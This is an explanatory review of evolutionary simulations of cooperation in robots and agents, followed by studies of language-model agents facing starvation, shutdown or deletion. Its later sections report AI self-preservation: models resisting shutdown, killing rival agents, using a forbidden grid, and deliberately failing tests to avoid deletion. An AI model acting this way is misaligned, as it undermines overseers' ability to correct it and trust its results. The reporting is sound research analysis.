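This is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964, and r is called relatedness. With b = 3 and c = 1, helpers do better than selfish agents only when r exceeds one third. They gain 0.5 more per meeting at r = 0.5 and 0.25 less at r = 0.25.

Relatives may meet often because offspring settle near their parents, or agents may recognise their own kind and help only them. Helping can also spread among unrelated agents that meet repeatedly, but only if they remember how their partners behaved, and few of the agents in this section have any memory.

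### Hamilton's rule in foraging robots

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule on simulated robots that push food items to a wall. Each robot inherited 33 genes, which set the connections of a small neural network. The network steered the robot's wheels and determined whether it kept the reward for an item or shared it. Keeping the reward earned the robot c points. Sharing it earned the robot nothing but split b points among the seven others in its group. Robots couldn't starve, but those with few points had little chance of passing on their genes, because all 1,600 robots in the population competed to reproduce and did so in proportion to their points.

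The team controlled relatedness by cloning. In one treatment, each group of eight contained three, three and two copies of three founders, so a robot's groupmate was its clone about a quarter of the time. Five levels of relatedness and five ratios of c to b made 25 treatments, each with 20 populations. After 500 generations, robots shared most of their food wherever r was greater than c/b and very little wherever r was smaller. Where the two were equal, average sharing stayed near its starting level of one half. Populations in those treatments also differed from one another more than ten times as much as populations in the other treatments did, as expected if only drift was changing the trait.

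The test was demanding because derivations of the rule usually assume that mutations have small effects, whereas over 40% of mutations in these robots changed foraging performance by more than 25%. Other features of the design made the rule more likely to hold. Each shared item gave the group the same benefit, however many other items its members shared, and robots competed across the whole population for places in the next generation. If each group had instead supplied exactly eight of the next generation's robots, a group of sharers would have gained nothing from its extra points, and selfish robots would have spread within mixed groups.

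The benefits of help don't always simply add up, because the value of one robot's help can depend on what the others do. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes an earlier experiment with small tokens that one robot could push and large tokens that needed at least two. A small token earned a point only for the robot that pushed it, while a large one earned a point for all ten robots in the group. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, and related robots evolved to push the large ones together.

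Biologists still debate how far the simple form of Hamilton's rule applies in such cases. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (Van Veelen, 2025) derives a set of nested rules for the many ways an individual's fitness can depend on the behaviour of others. A commentary on it, *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, notes that simple linear models can't capture cooperation in real organisms.

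The evidence that agents help relatives more than strangers is stronger. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots foraged in pairs for 500 generations, either with a clone or with a random partner. Helping rose to high levels among clones in all ten runs. Robots with random partners evolved to actively avoid helping, and helped less often than they would have by accident.

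### Robots that stopped revealing where the food was

Selection can also favour withholding information. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) simulated 100 groups of ten unrelated robots. Each group searched an arena containing a food source and a poison source that looked alike from a distance. A robot gained a point for every moment near the food and lost one for every moment near the poison. Its 33 genes controlled its movements and a blue light that the other robots could see. As in the sharing experiment, no robot died early, but only the top-scoring 20% of the whole population reproduced.

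In a first set of runs, the robots flashed at random half of the time. Because successful robots stayed at the food, most of the light came from there, and within ten generations robots had evolved to approach it. This harmed the robots that had arrived first, because only eight of the ten could feed at once and newcomers sometimes pushed others away.

The team then let the rate of flashing evolve. The light became a better guide to the food until generation 16, when robots were gathering there but still flashing freely. After that, its usefulness fell sharply. By the end, robots near the food emitted light about 12% of the time, down from 50% at the start.

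Concealment never became complete, because its advantage shrank as it spread. As the light became less informative, robots evolved to pay less attention to it, so a robot that flashed at the food attracted fewer rivals and lost less. Selection against flashing became too weak to remove all the mutants that flashed there. In the last ten generations, 62% of robots never flashed near the food, but 11% did so more than half of the time. When the team cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through the run, flashing near the food fell by a third, but the light remained just as informative because more robots were now at the food.

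The result depends on the robots being unrelated and on each losing out when others arrive. The second condition held because there were too few places at the food, but the team did not vary the number of places, so the experiment can't show how concealment changes with the severity of the shortage. The robots also didn't need any notion of what their rivals knew, so their concealment was simpler than the deception that later experiments found among language-model agents.

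### Helping neighbours with the same tag

In the robot experiments, the researchers decided which robots met, but in *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006), by Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod, the agents' reproduction determines which agents meet. The agents live on a grid that wraps around at the edges and interact with their four neighbours. Each inherits a visible tag, such as a colour, and two rules: whether to help neighbours with the same tag and whether to help those with a different one. This gives four strategies: humanitarians help everyone, selfish agents help no one, ethnocentric agents help only their own tag, and traitors help only other tags.

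In *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One's Children Close Fuels It*, Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011) repeated the model on a 50 by 50 grid with four tags. In each cycle, every agent starts with a 12% chance of reproducing, loses one percentage point for each neighbour it helps, and gains b points for each neighbour that helps it. If b is 3, an agent that exchanges help with four neighbours has a 20% chance, while a selfish agent helped by four neighbours has a 24% chance. Space is the scarce resource, because offspring settle in an empty neighbouring cell and an agent without one can't reproduce. Every agent has the same 10% chance of dying in each cycle, so behaviour affects only births.

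Ethnocentric agents come to dominate the population in this model. To find out why, Kaznatcheev and Shultz removed the tags, the local placement of offspring, or both, and ran each version 30 times at each of six ratios of b to c. Helping became established only when offspring settled next to their parents, and it then spread at about the same rate with or without tags.

Tags began to matter after about 300 cycles, when the grid filled up and clusters of helpers met clusters of selfish agents. Helping then declined in runs without tags. Tags changed the level of cooperation by more than 40% when the benefit of help was twice its cost, but by less than 10% when it was four times the cost. This fits Hamilton's rule. If help is worth four times its cost, helping benefits a lineage as long as one recipient in four belongs to it, and living near one's parents can ensure this without tags.

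The spread of helping therefore depends on where offspring settle, as did the spread of built-in lifespans in the previous section. Jansson (2013), in *Pitfalls in Spatial Modelling of Ethnocentrism*, objects that an agent's neighbours in this model are mostly its clones, so the model reveals little about how people treat strangers. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* finds the results sensitive to assumptions about geography, and reports more cooperation when the model has no groups. That contradicts Kaznatcheev and Shultz's finding that tags help to maintain cooperation, but both studies found that cooperation can arise without tags. Kaznatcheev had found earlier that the ethnocentric strategy does poorly if telling tags apart lowers an agent's chance of reproducing by enough.

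### Raiders and defenders

Hammond and Axelrod's agents could choose only whether to help. In *Evolution of cooperative strategies from first principles*, Turchin and Burtsev (2006) let strategies evolve out of elementary actions such as moving, eating and attacking. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (*The Panda's Thumb*, 2006) describes the design. Agents live on a 30 by 30 grid, and each cell regularly receives a fixed amount of food. Any number of agents can share a cell, so food, not space, limits the population. Every action except eating uses up some of an agent's reserve, and an agent that can't refill it dies. When an agent divides, the offspring starts in the same cell with half of the reserve.

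Offspring inherit the connections of a simple neural network, with mutations, and a marker of ten numbers that identifies their lineage. The first agents could only move towards food, eat and divide. Other actions, including attack, became possible only after mutations connected them to what the agents sensed.

When agents couldn't detect markers, three strategies evolved. Doves fled from other agents, hawks entered neighbouring cells to attack and rob them, and "bourgeois" agents stayed in one cell and attacked intruders. Hawks and doves evolved even when food was scarce. The bourgeois strategy needed enough food in each cell to feed an agent that never moved, and it came to dominate above that level.

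When agents could detect markers, each strategy took a cooperative form. Cooperative doves left a cell to avoid competing with their own kind. "Ravens" did the same but attacked outsiders. "Starlings" shared a cell and jointly attacked intruders, as real starlings mob a hawk. Starlings could evolve only where a cell held enough food for several agents, while ravens could also evolve where food was scarcer.

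Scarcity therefore favoured roaming attackers over settled defenders because staying put was impossible, not because hunger made attack more profitable. Plenty did not produce peaceful agents either, since starlings and bourgeois agents also fight, but they differed in whom they attacked and where.

Turchin and Burtsev conclude that cooperative strategies can evolve if agents can perceive one another's inherited markers. This works because agents inherit marker and behaviour together, so a similar marker usually indicates a relative that behaves similarly. An agent could in principle keep its group's marker but rob the group, as cheaters exploited Tierra's social organisms.

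### Does shortage itself make agents more aggressive?

In Turchin and Burtsev's model, the food supply affects how agents can live as well as how hungry they are. The simpler model in *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (Requejo and Camacho, 2013) isolates the effect of supply. Its population is large and well mixed, and every agent holds either one unit of energy or none. All agents receive energy at the same rate, and one that already holds a unit splits in two when it receives another. Deaths are random and keep the population size constant. "Defectors" attack other agents to steal their energy, while "cooperators" are merely agents that never attack. Offspring inherit their parent's type without mutation.

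A defector needs a unit of energy to attack, and each attack uses it up with probability q. The outcome depends on β, the attack rate divided by the rate at which each agent receives energy. Defectors take over if β is below a threshold of roughly 1/q³, and cooperators survive alongside them if it is above. At q = 0.5, the exact threshold is 7.58, so cooperators die out when β is 5. Halving the energy supply then raises β to 10, and cooperators can survive, though they never take over completely.

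This happens because scarcity leaves fewer defectors with the energy to attack. Defectors also rob one another, which leaves even fewer able to attack. At q = 0.5, cooperators can survive once defectors with the energy to attack make up less than about a quarter of the population. This result assumes that an agent needs energy to attack. If agents without energy attacked most, scarcity could have the opposite effect.

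The fixed number of agents also matters. In Requejo and Camacho's earlier models, a smaller food supply reduced the population in the same proportion and left the mix of types unchanged. Scarcity can't alter selection through hunger if deaths quickly restore each survivor's share of the food. Cooperators could still survive in such models under some settings. *Analytical models for well-mixed populations of cooperators and defectors under limiting resources (2012)* reports this result both when a shortage limits only reproduction and when it also limits survival.

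In *Environmental adversity and uncertainty favour cooperation*, Andras, Lazarus and Roberts (2007) simulated agents that need resources to live and die if they don't have enough. Each agent inherits a probability of cooperating and plays a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with one of its ten nearest neighbours. The team ran 20 populations of about 1,500 agents at each of three levels of payoff unpredictability. The populations that survived evolved more cooperation when payoffs were less predictable. Andras and colleagues suggest that cooperation works like insurance, because it evens out the agents' gains and losses.

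The cooperation in their simulation could have other explanations. Offspring start beside their siblings, so relatedness may account for part of it. In some meetings, an agent also gained nothing by competing against a cooperator, and these meetings became more common as payoffs became less predictable. If uncooperative populations died out more often in the riskier worlds, the surviving populations would also look more cooperative even if selection within each population had not changed.

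The energy-limited programs of Jha and colleagues seldom stole from one another. The energy lost in each theft doesn't seem to explain this by itself, because the share of programs that stole stayed at around a fifth when the team varied the loss from 5% to 75%. But a program that steals a great deal can leave the pair with too little energy for the thief to finish copying itself.

Jha and colleagues then built a simpler model to test whether the order of events matters. Two cooperators gain 2 units of energy each when they meet, and two defectors lose 0.5 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. The agent with more energy is more likely to replace the other with a copy of itself. Defectors take over if the simulation compares the agents' energy after the meeting, because the energy a defector gains from a cooperator helps it win. Cooperators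 take over if the comparison comes before the meeting, because the defector's gain then comes too late to affect the result. Cooperators also take over if the copying comes first, because each agent then meets its own copy (a relatedness of 1).

All three versions have the same payoffs, and defectors that meet drain the same amount of energy, so shortage alone can't determine which type wins. When the order of events could evolve along with behaviour, cooperators took over if two defectors lost energy or broke even, and kept a substantial share of the population even if two defectors gained energy.

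An uneven energy supply was harder to cope with. In the full simulation, Jha and colleagues gave some locations much more energy than others. When programs interacted with random partners, the population ended up with simple programs and little energy. When they interacted only with their neighbours, efficient copiers evolved in the rich areas and later spread into the poor ones.

Shortage can favour cooperation more directly when agents can't survive alone. In *Dying to cooperate*, Ibbotson, Jimenez-Romero and Page (2021) modelled a Stag Hunt, a game in which hunters can catch large prey only together. Only cooperative foragers survived in the harshest environments. In favourable ones, they did worse than solitary hunters when they failed to coordinate, though letting agents communicate their intentions removed most of this disadvantage. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation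 in threshold public-good games* gives a related reason. When a catch needs more hunters, each one's effort is more likely to decide whether the hunt succeeds, so an agent that holds back is more likely to go hungry.

By contrast, *Environmental adversity is associated with lower investment in collective actions* links hardship in people to smaller contributions. It notes that theory allows either result, because people may pool resources to survive a famine or hardship may force them to concentrate on their own needs. But this evidence concerns how individuals behave under hardship, not which inherited tendencies spread. Selection in a harsh world could still favour agents that help their neighbours, even if each gives less when its own reserve is low.

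## How do language-model agents behave when running out of energy means removal?

The simulations in the previous section show which inherited tendencies spread when food is short. Since 2025, several researchers have used language-model agents to study what an agent does as its own energy runs out. They put the agents in worlds where running out means deletion. In their main trials, agents inherit no differences in behaviour, so natural selection plays no part.

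### Sugarscape with language models

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, conclude that some models do. Their simulation uses a 30 by 30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, but a language model chooses each agent's actions instead of Sugarscape's fixed movement rule. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put or sending a message uses 1, and stepping onto a food source gives 50. An agent can also give energy to a neighbour, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to produce an offspring. The simulation permanently deletes agents that run out of energy.

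Masumori and Ikegami tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their system prompt never sets survival as a goal, but it describes the agents as living things. An agent without energy will "die", and it can "attack and kill" others. At every step, the agent receives its energy level, its age in "steps survived" and the names of its parent and descendants, and it must describe its "thoughts and feelings" before it acts. In preliminary runs, milder wording for the attack made little difference, but the researchers kept the rest of this vocabulary.

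When food was plentiful and agents couldn't attack or share, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Most reproduced when their energy was near the minimum of 150 units, while some saved much more first. Masumori and Ikegami describe these as diverse reproductive strategies. But every agent ran on the same model with the same system prompt, so the differences came from local circumstances and randomness in the model's output, and the population did not evolve as it grew.

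### Two agents with no food

The main evidence for an instinct comes from a smaller test. Two agents stand side by side with 20 units of energy each, and the grid contains no food. An agent lasts about 20 steps if it stays still and about 40 if it immediately kills the other. Even then, it starves unless help arrives, and nothing in the prompt suggests that help will. Masumori and Ikegami reason that if help did arrive, only one agent could live long enough to benefit.

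GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and the two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models, including GPT-4.1 and both Claude models, never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3% of trials. One attacker messaged its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." In many trials, the agents searched for food together until they starved.

In another test, agents had 20 steps to collect a treasure to the north. The route was either safe or blocked by poison, with a warning that an agent stepping on it would "die soon". The table shows the results of both tests, including a version of the two-agent test that adds the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt.

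| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, "game" | Shared, "game" | Complied, safe route | Complied, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
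| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 83.3% |

Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number of trials, but there were probably six per cell, because every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. The spread of the results also fits six trials. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.333 transfers per trial with a standard deviation of 0.816, which is what six trials give if one has two transfers and the rest have none.

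With so few trials, only the largest differences mean much. If GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were equally likely to attack, a difference as large as five attacks in six trials versus none would occur only about 1.5% of the time. The effect of the "game" sentence on GPT-4o is less certain, because a difference of five attacks versus one would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Seeing no attacks in six trials is also weak evidence that a model won't attack, because a model that attacks in 30% of trials would produce that result about 12% of the time.

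The compliance figures are also hard to interpret because the models that complied every time seem to have died about halfway along the poisoned route. They advanced only 6.7 steps on average, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe one. If they did die there, they complied by walking into the poison without reaching the treasure, and an agent that stopped at the edge lost no treasure it could have collected. GPT-4o made an average of 11 sideways or other non-northward moves near the boundary, which Masumori and Ikegami count as hesitation, but an agent looking for a way round would make the same moves.

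### Instinct, imitation or the prompt?

Most models protected themselves in at most one of the two tests, though a general drive to survive should affect both. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half of the trials but walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused the poison but gave its own energy away. Only GPT-4o put itself first in most trials of both tests. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they count among the larger ones, never attacked and always entered the poison.

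Hunger may not have caused all the attacks either. One attacker said it attacked because the other agent had already attacked it. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a similar world in which agents know their remaining energy and lifetime. Two of its agents took energy from each other in turn. One claimed self-defence, and the exchange ended when the other withdrew.

Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to training text. People often write about finding food, avoiding danger and fighting when desperate, and a model trained to predict such writing may learn to reason in the same way. This is plausible, and it would explain the apologies as well as the attacks. But it is a weaker claim than "instinct" suggests. Animals have survival instincts because ancestors with them left more offspring, and language models have no such history. If the models are continuing a familiar kind of story, their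 behaviour should depend on which story the prompt resembles.

Experiments with fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, show that text defending an AI's survival can teach a model to do the same. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), the examples were short answers that treated a model's continued operation as worth preserving. One replied to "Are you alive?" by explaining that shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers then tested the models in 36 interactive scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar threats, and found that the trained behaviour carried over. In one conversation, a model argued strongly for its own survival but did not refuse or deceive. The experiment can't show whether ordinary training text had the same effect on GPT-4o.

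Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less with the "game" sentence in the prompt because its earlier attacks came from a genuine instinct, which a game did not trigger. But a model that imitates human writing should also change its behaviour when the prompt changes from a famine to a game, so the drop in attacks doesn't show which explanation is right. Neither explains why Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often with the sentence as without it. Signs of a game also don't change models' behaviour in a consistent direction. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), adding explicit numerical payoffs to realistic scenarios made the GPT-5 family and several other models choose the best outcome for the group less often, by 15 to 30 percentage points. GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet barely changed.

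### When the prompt makes survival the goal

The agents in two other studies were told to survive, so these studies show how models act when given a survival goal, but they can't show that such a goal arises by itself.

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put four copies of the same model in a simulation called DECIDE-SIM. The prompt makes surviving 13 rounds each agent's "primary goal". Each agent uses 1 unit of power per round, and the simulation permanently removes any that run out. Agents can draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a grid that supplies hospitals and homes. The prompt forbids using the grid as "a major ethical violation".

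Mohammadi and Yavari calculate that an agent needs 12.5 units to survive the whole game. Agents start with 10, 15 or 30 units, so only those that start with 10 need more. Even then, all four can survive if each takes 2.5 units from the battery.

Several models used the forbidden grid heavily whether they needed it or not. The four Gemini 2.0 Flash agents used it an average of 24.7 times per game when they started with 30 units and 36 times when they started with 10. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the figures were 19.7 and 31.3. These averages come from ten games each, so the effect of scarcity is better established than any result from the two-agent test. But much of the misconduct occurred when the agents already had more than twice the power they needed. In one game, a Gemini agent with 16 units and at most nine rounds left described its power as "dangerously low". This looks more like taking an instruction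 to survive too far than responding to a shortage of power.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B almost never used the grid. When their agents started with 10 units, only 45% and 40% survived, respectively, although the battery held enough for everyone. Both models showed restraint towards humans, but their agents often failed to share a small supply. Most models also hardly ever gave power to one another.

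The prompt had a large effect here too. Mohammadi and Yavari added two directives to it, one about feeling guilt after using the grid and one about feeling satisfaction after exchanging power. At the lowest starting level, Gemini 2.0 Flash's use of the grid fell from 36 times per game to 8.5, with survival still its stated goal, while Qwen's fell only from 31.3 to 20.8. When the simulation instead delivered a message about guilt after each offence and one about satisfaction after cooperation, Gemini used the grid 8.2 times per game and Qwen 6.9.

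*Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used an even stronger instruction: "Avoiding death is always your top priority." Language models play a robot servant, its owner and another human, who are trapped in a town with 15 units of food each and no new supplies. The models are also told that a person could take other people's food by force.

The robots did little harm in the main runs. Those using GPT-4o committed no violations in three runs, while those using DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.33, nearly all of them spying. No robot stole or killed. However, robots starved with most of their food uneaten. They needed 3 units a day to stay healthy, so 15 units could have lasted five days, but GPT-4o's robots died after two days on average with 12 units left. The prompt describes a servant that eats dinner at about five, and one robot planned to spend its day monitoring food and helping its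 owner, and to eat a single meal in the evening. The servant's routine seems to have shaped the robot's behaviour more than the order to avoid death.

Some models planned to steal when the shortage was extreme. Chen and colleagues gave the robot no food, its owner 10 units and the other human 100, and collected ten first-day plans from each model. DeepSeek-R1's plans contained 36 violations, 17 of them thefts. o4-mini's plans contained two violations, and DeepSeek-V3's contained none. Adding a prompt about ethics eliminated all the violations.

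### Does moderate hunger encourage trade?

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied upkeep, the amount of food each agent uses per turn, instead of the wording. The title refers to a rule from psychology, first proposed in 1908, that performance is best at intermediate levels of stress. Sixteen agents, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gather food, trade, train and fight on a 9 by 9 grid, and die when their food runs out. At most 24 units of food grow back each turn. That is enough for 12 agents at an upkeep of 2 but only three at an upkeep of 7, so every game starts with more agents than the grid can sustain.

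| Upkeep | Turns | Completed trades | Trades per turn | Trade actions, share of all actions | Attacks, share of all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 60 | 11 and 12 | 0.18 and 0.20 | 2.8% and 4.4% | 11.7% and 11.5% |
| 4 | 60 | 12 | 0.20 | 3.9% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 60 | 29 | 0.48 | 8.4% | 14.6% |
| 6 | 58 | 16 | 0.28 | 6.5% | 12.7% |
| 7 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks at medium pressure, because trades rise to 29 at an upkeep of 5 and then fall. Much of the fall to 8 trades at an upkeep of 7 reflects a shorter game, which ended after 20 turns because only one agent was left. Agents in that game traded almost as often per turn as at the peak, and trading made up a larger share of their actions than at any other level. Game length can't explain the drop at an upkeep of 6, but that setting was run only once, as was every other setting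 except an upkeep of 2.

The two runs at an upkeep of 2 used the same random seed, so their close agreement is weak evidence for Pasichnyk's view that results vary little. On an earlier version of the simulator, three runs with the same upkeep and number of food sites produced 37, 4 and 0 trades, the highest of which exceeds the supposed peak. The rise in trade from low to medium upkeep may be real, but these runs don't establish a curve.

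Pasichnyk also reports that agents did little but move under extreme pressure. That result comes from earlier games in which food sites became scarcer as upkeep rose. In the controlled runs, moves made up 23% of agents' actions at an upkeep of 7, a smaller share than at an upkeep of 2.

Attacks made up a similar share of actions at every upkeep level, so higher upkeep did not clearly make these agents more violent. They fought even at the lowest upkeep, unlike the Claude models in Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent test. The difference could be because the two studies used different versions of Claude, or because Pasichnyk's prompt opens by placing the agent in a "survival arena".

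In one separate run, offspring inherited an average of their parents' attributes, such as strength and speed, with small random changes. Agents never attacked each other in that run, which Pasichnyk attributes to competition for mates replacing competition to survive. But the grid was also smaller and agents had new ways to communicate and reproduce, so a single run can't isolate the cause. The run produced only three offspring, too few to show selection, and all of them used the same model as their parents.

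### What newer models do when facing deletion

Tests of newer models mostly involve shutdown or replacement by another system rather than starvation. This makes it easier to distinguish a model's efforts to preserve itself from its response to an assigned role.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether to replace an AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered once as the existing system and once as the proposed replacement, with the same performance figures both times. In more than 40% of scenarios, 13 of the models defended the old system when that was their role and recommended the new one when the roles were reversed. GPT-5.2 did so in 61.3% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5%. A model that changes sides whenever the prompt does is defending its assigned role and has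 no stable view of which system it is.

A model's answer can also depend on who it is told will see it. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between an ethical option and a harmful one that would save them from shutdown. Each model chose twice, once in a "superficial thought" for users and once in an "inner thought" that nobody else would see. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its superficial thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones. Lu and colleagues treat the inner thought as a guide to what the model would do. But asking for two separate thoughts can encourage a model to make them differ, and one Qwen3 model showed the opposite pattern, choosing the harmful option in 25.3% of its superficial thoughts and 1.3% of its inner ones.

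Tests that measure actions provide the best evidence that models sometimes protect themselves. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models tools and had a simulated human let each model make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or report its own fault. In 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, the agent tried to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome the human needed. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

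Agents blocked their permanent deletion in 24% of episodes, but blocked a switch to a restricted mode that kept their data in only 12%. They cited their own fate in 10% of episodes when facing deletion and 3% when facing the restricted mode, while they cited the task in 12% of episodes in both cases. In another comparison, agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when it would not. Agents behaved differently when their own stake changed, which is stronger evidence of self-protection than the energy simulations provide.

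Agents also resisted for the sake of other people. An agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory contained the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents resisted at least as often when a cost cut threatened an ordinary software tool as when it threatened them.

Models may behave differently if they realise that the danger is simulated, but recognising a test need not stop them from protecting themselves. When Zhang and colleagues told agents that they were in an evaluation, the rate of self-preservation fell only from 68% to 60%. Two of the three models whose reasoning they saved called almost every episode a test and still resisted. The effect is harder to judge in the energy simulations. Grid coordinates, food worth exactly 50 units and a limit of 60 agents would show most readers that nothing real is at stake, and a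 model may draw the same conclusion.

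## What happens when language-model agents must earn the resources they run on?

In the grid simulations of the previous section, agents used energy to move or send messages, but not to reason. An agent could write a page of reasoning before every step and run out of energy no sooner than one that wrote a line. In real use, somebody pays for every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model generates.

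Earlier work on shared resources didn't make agents earn their computation either. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, in which a group of language-model agents lives off a common resource that it must not exhaust. All but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and the highest survival rate was below 54%. Most models couldn't work out how their actions would affect the group in the long run. Communication helped, and so did "universalization", or asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced these results. They also found that models trained to reason did better than general-purpose models of similar size but used more computation, which GovSim didn't count against an agent's survival.

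### Energy for every token

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) describes a small economy in which five language-model agents must earn the energy they run on by answering multiple-choice exam questions, called jobs. Each simulated day offers four easy, four medium and four hard jobs. A correct answer earns 200 units of energy on an easy job, 500 on a medium one and 800 on a hard one. A wrong answer earns nothing, and the agent still loses the energy it used for reasoning. Agents that solve the same job split the reward.

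The day begins with a discussion in which every active agent recommends an action to each agent, including itself. Each agent then chooses for itself whether to attempt a job, donate energy to another agent, or stay idle and lose 10 units of energy. When choosing, it can see the questions but not the answer options, which discourages it from solving a job before committing to one. Donations then take effect and agents attempt their jobs. An agent that reaches zero energy stops, and only a donation can restart it.

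Agents pay for the tokens they generate in the discussion and while choosing, as well as for those they use on the job itself. The energy cost is

C = 0.015 × T × √S

where T is the number of tokens and S is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. For 2,000 tokens, a model with 4 billion parameters pays 0.015 × 2,000 × 2 = 60 units, and one with 9 billion pays 0.015 × 2,000 × 3 = 90.

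The price of tokens affects how much thinking is worthwhile. Suppose 3,000 extra tokens would raise an agent's chance of solving a medium job from 50% to 75%. The improvement is worth 125 units on average. The extra tokens cost the smaller model 90 units and the larger one 135, so only the smaller one gains by thinking longer.

### Working for oneself or for the group

Hansen and colleagues prompted all agents to stay active and, depending on the version, to maximise either each agent's own energy or the total energy of all five. They ran each version five times, for up to 30 rounds.

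| Model | Size (billions) | Rounds active, own goal | Rounds active, group goal | Efficiency, own goal | Efficiency, group goal | Donations, share of actions, group goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 4 | 30.0 | 23.8 | 1.39 | 0.71 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 4 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.13 | 0.91 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 14.0 | 19.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 13% |
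| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0% |

Efficiency is the energy an agent earned from jobs divided by the energy it spent, so an agent with an efficiency below 1 is running down its reserve. Under the individual goal, where agents worked for themselves, the three small models survived every run and the two larger ones ran out of energy in every run. The largest spent an average of 451 units per round. At that rate, it lost about 250 units even when it answered an easy job correctly, and it would have had to solve 56% of hard jobs to break even. Yet across all the experiments, nearly half the jobs it chose under the individual goal were easy.

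No agent donated in this version, so deactivation was permanent in practice. Under the group goal, agents donated often, almost always to the two larger models, which together received 59 donations over the five runs. No other model received more than three.

Gemma4-E4B gave the most. Its efficiency fell from 1.39 to 0.71, and it ran out of energy in two of the five runs, which it had never done when working for itself. Most of the drop in efficiency came from what it gave away. Its earnings appear to have fallen by only about a fifth, from 176 to 139 units per round (estimated by multiplying average efficiency by average spending), although it attempted jobs on only 68% of its turns. Its spending, which seems to include donations, rose from 127 to 196.

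Hansen and colleagues interpret the donations as an attempt to preserve the group's capacity to earn. If so, the donations served that purpose poorly, because even when Qwen3-8B kept all its energy, it earned only 0.55 units for every unit it spent and would gradually use up whatever it received. To get the highest total, the agents would probably have done better to leave both larger models switched off.

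### Why the larger models ran out

A further experiment removed model size from the energy formula, so every model used 0.015 units per token. All five agents then survived every run under both goals, and none donated, even when told to maximise the group's energy. Agents in the main experiment therefore seem to have donated to rescue others, not out of a general habit of sharing.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the size penalty, because it also made tokens cheaper for everyone. The price fell by half for the 4-billion-parameter models and by two thirds for the largest one, which would have made survival easier even if the price gap between them had stayed the same. A cleaner test would have charged all five models 0.03 units, the price the small ones paid in the main experiment.

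If the agents had behaved the same way at double the price, their efficiency would have halved. As a rough estimate from the published figures, the small models would then have had efficiencies of about 1.1 to 1.4 under the individual goal, and the two larger ones about 0.87 and 0.76. Even with no size penalty, the larger models would have run at a loss, because they earned only a little more per round than the small models but generated roughly twice as many tokens.

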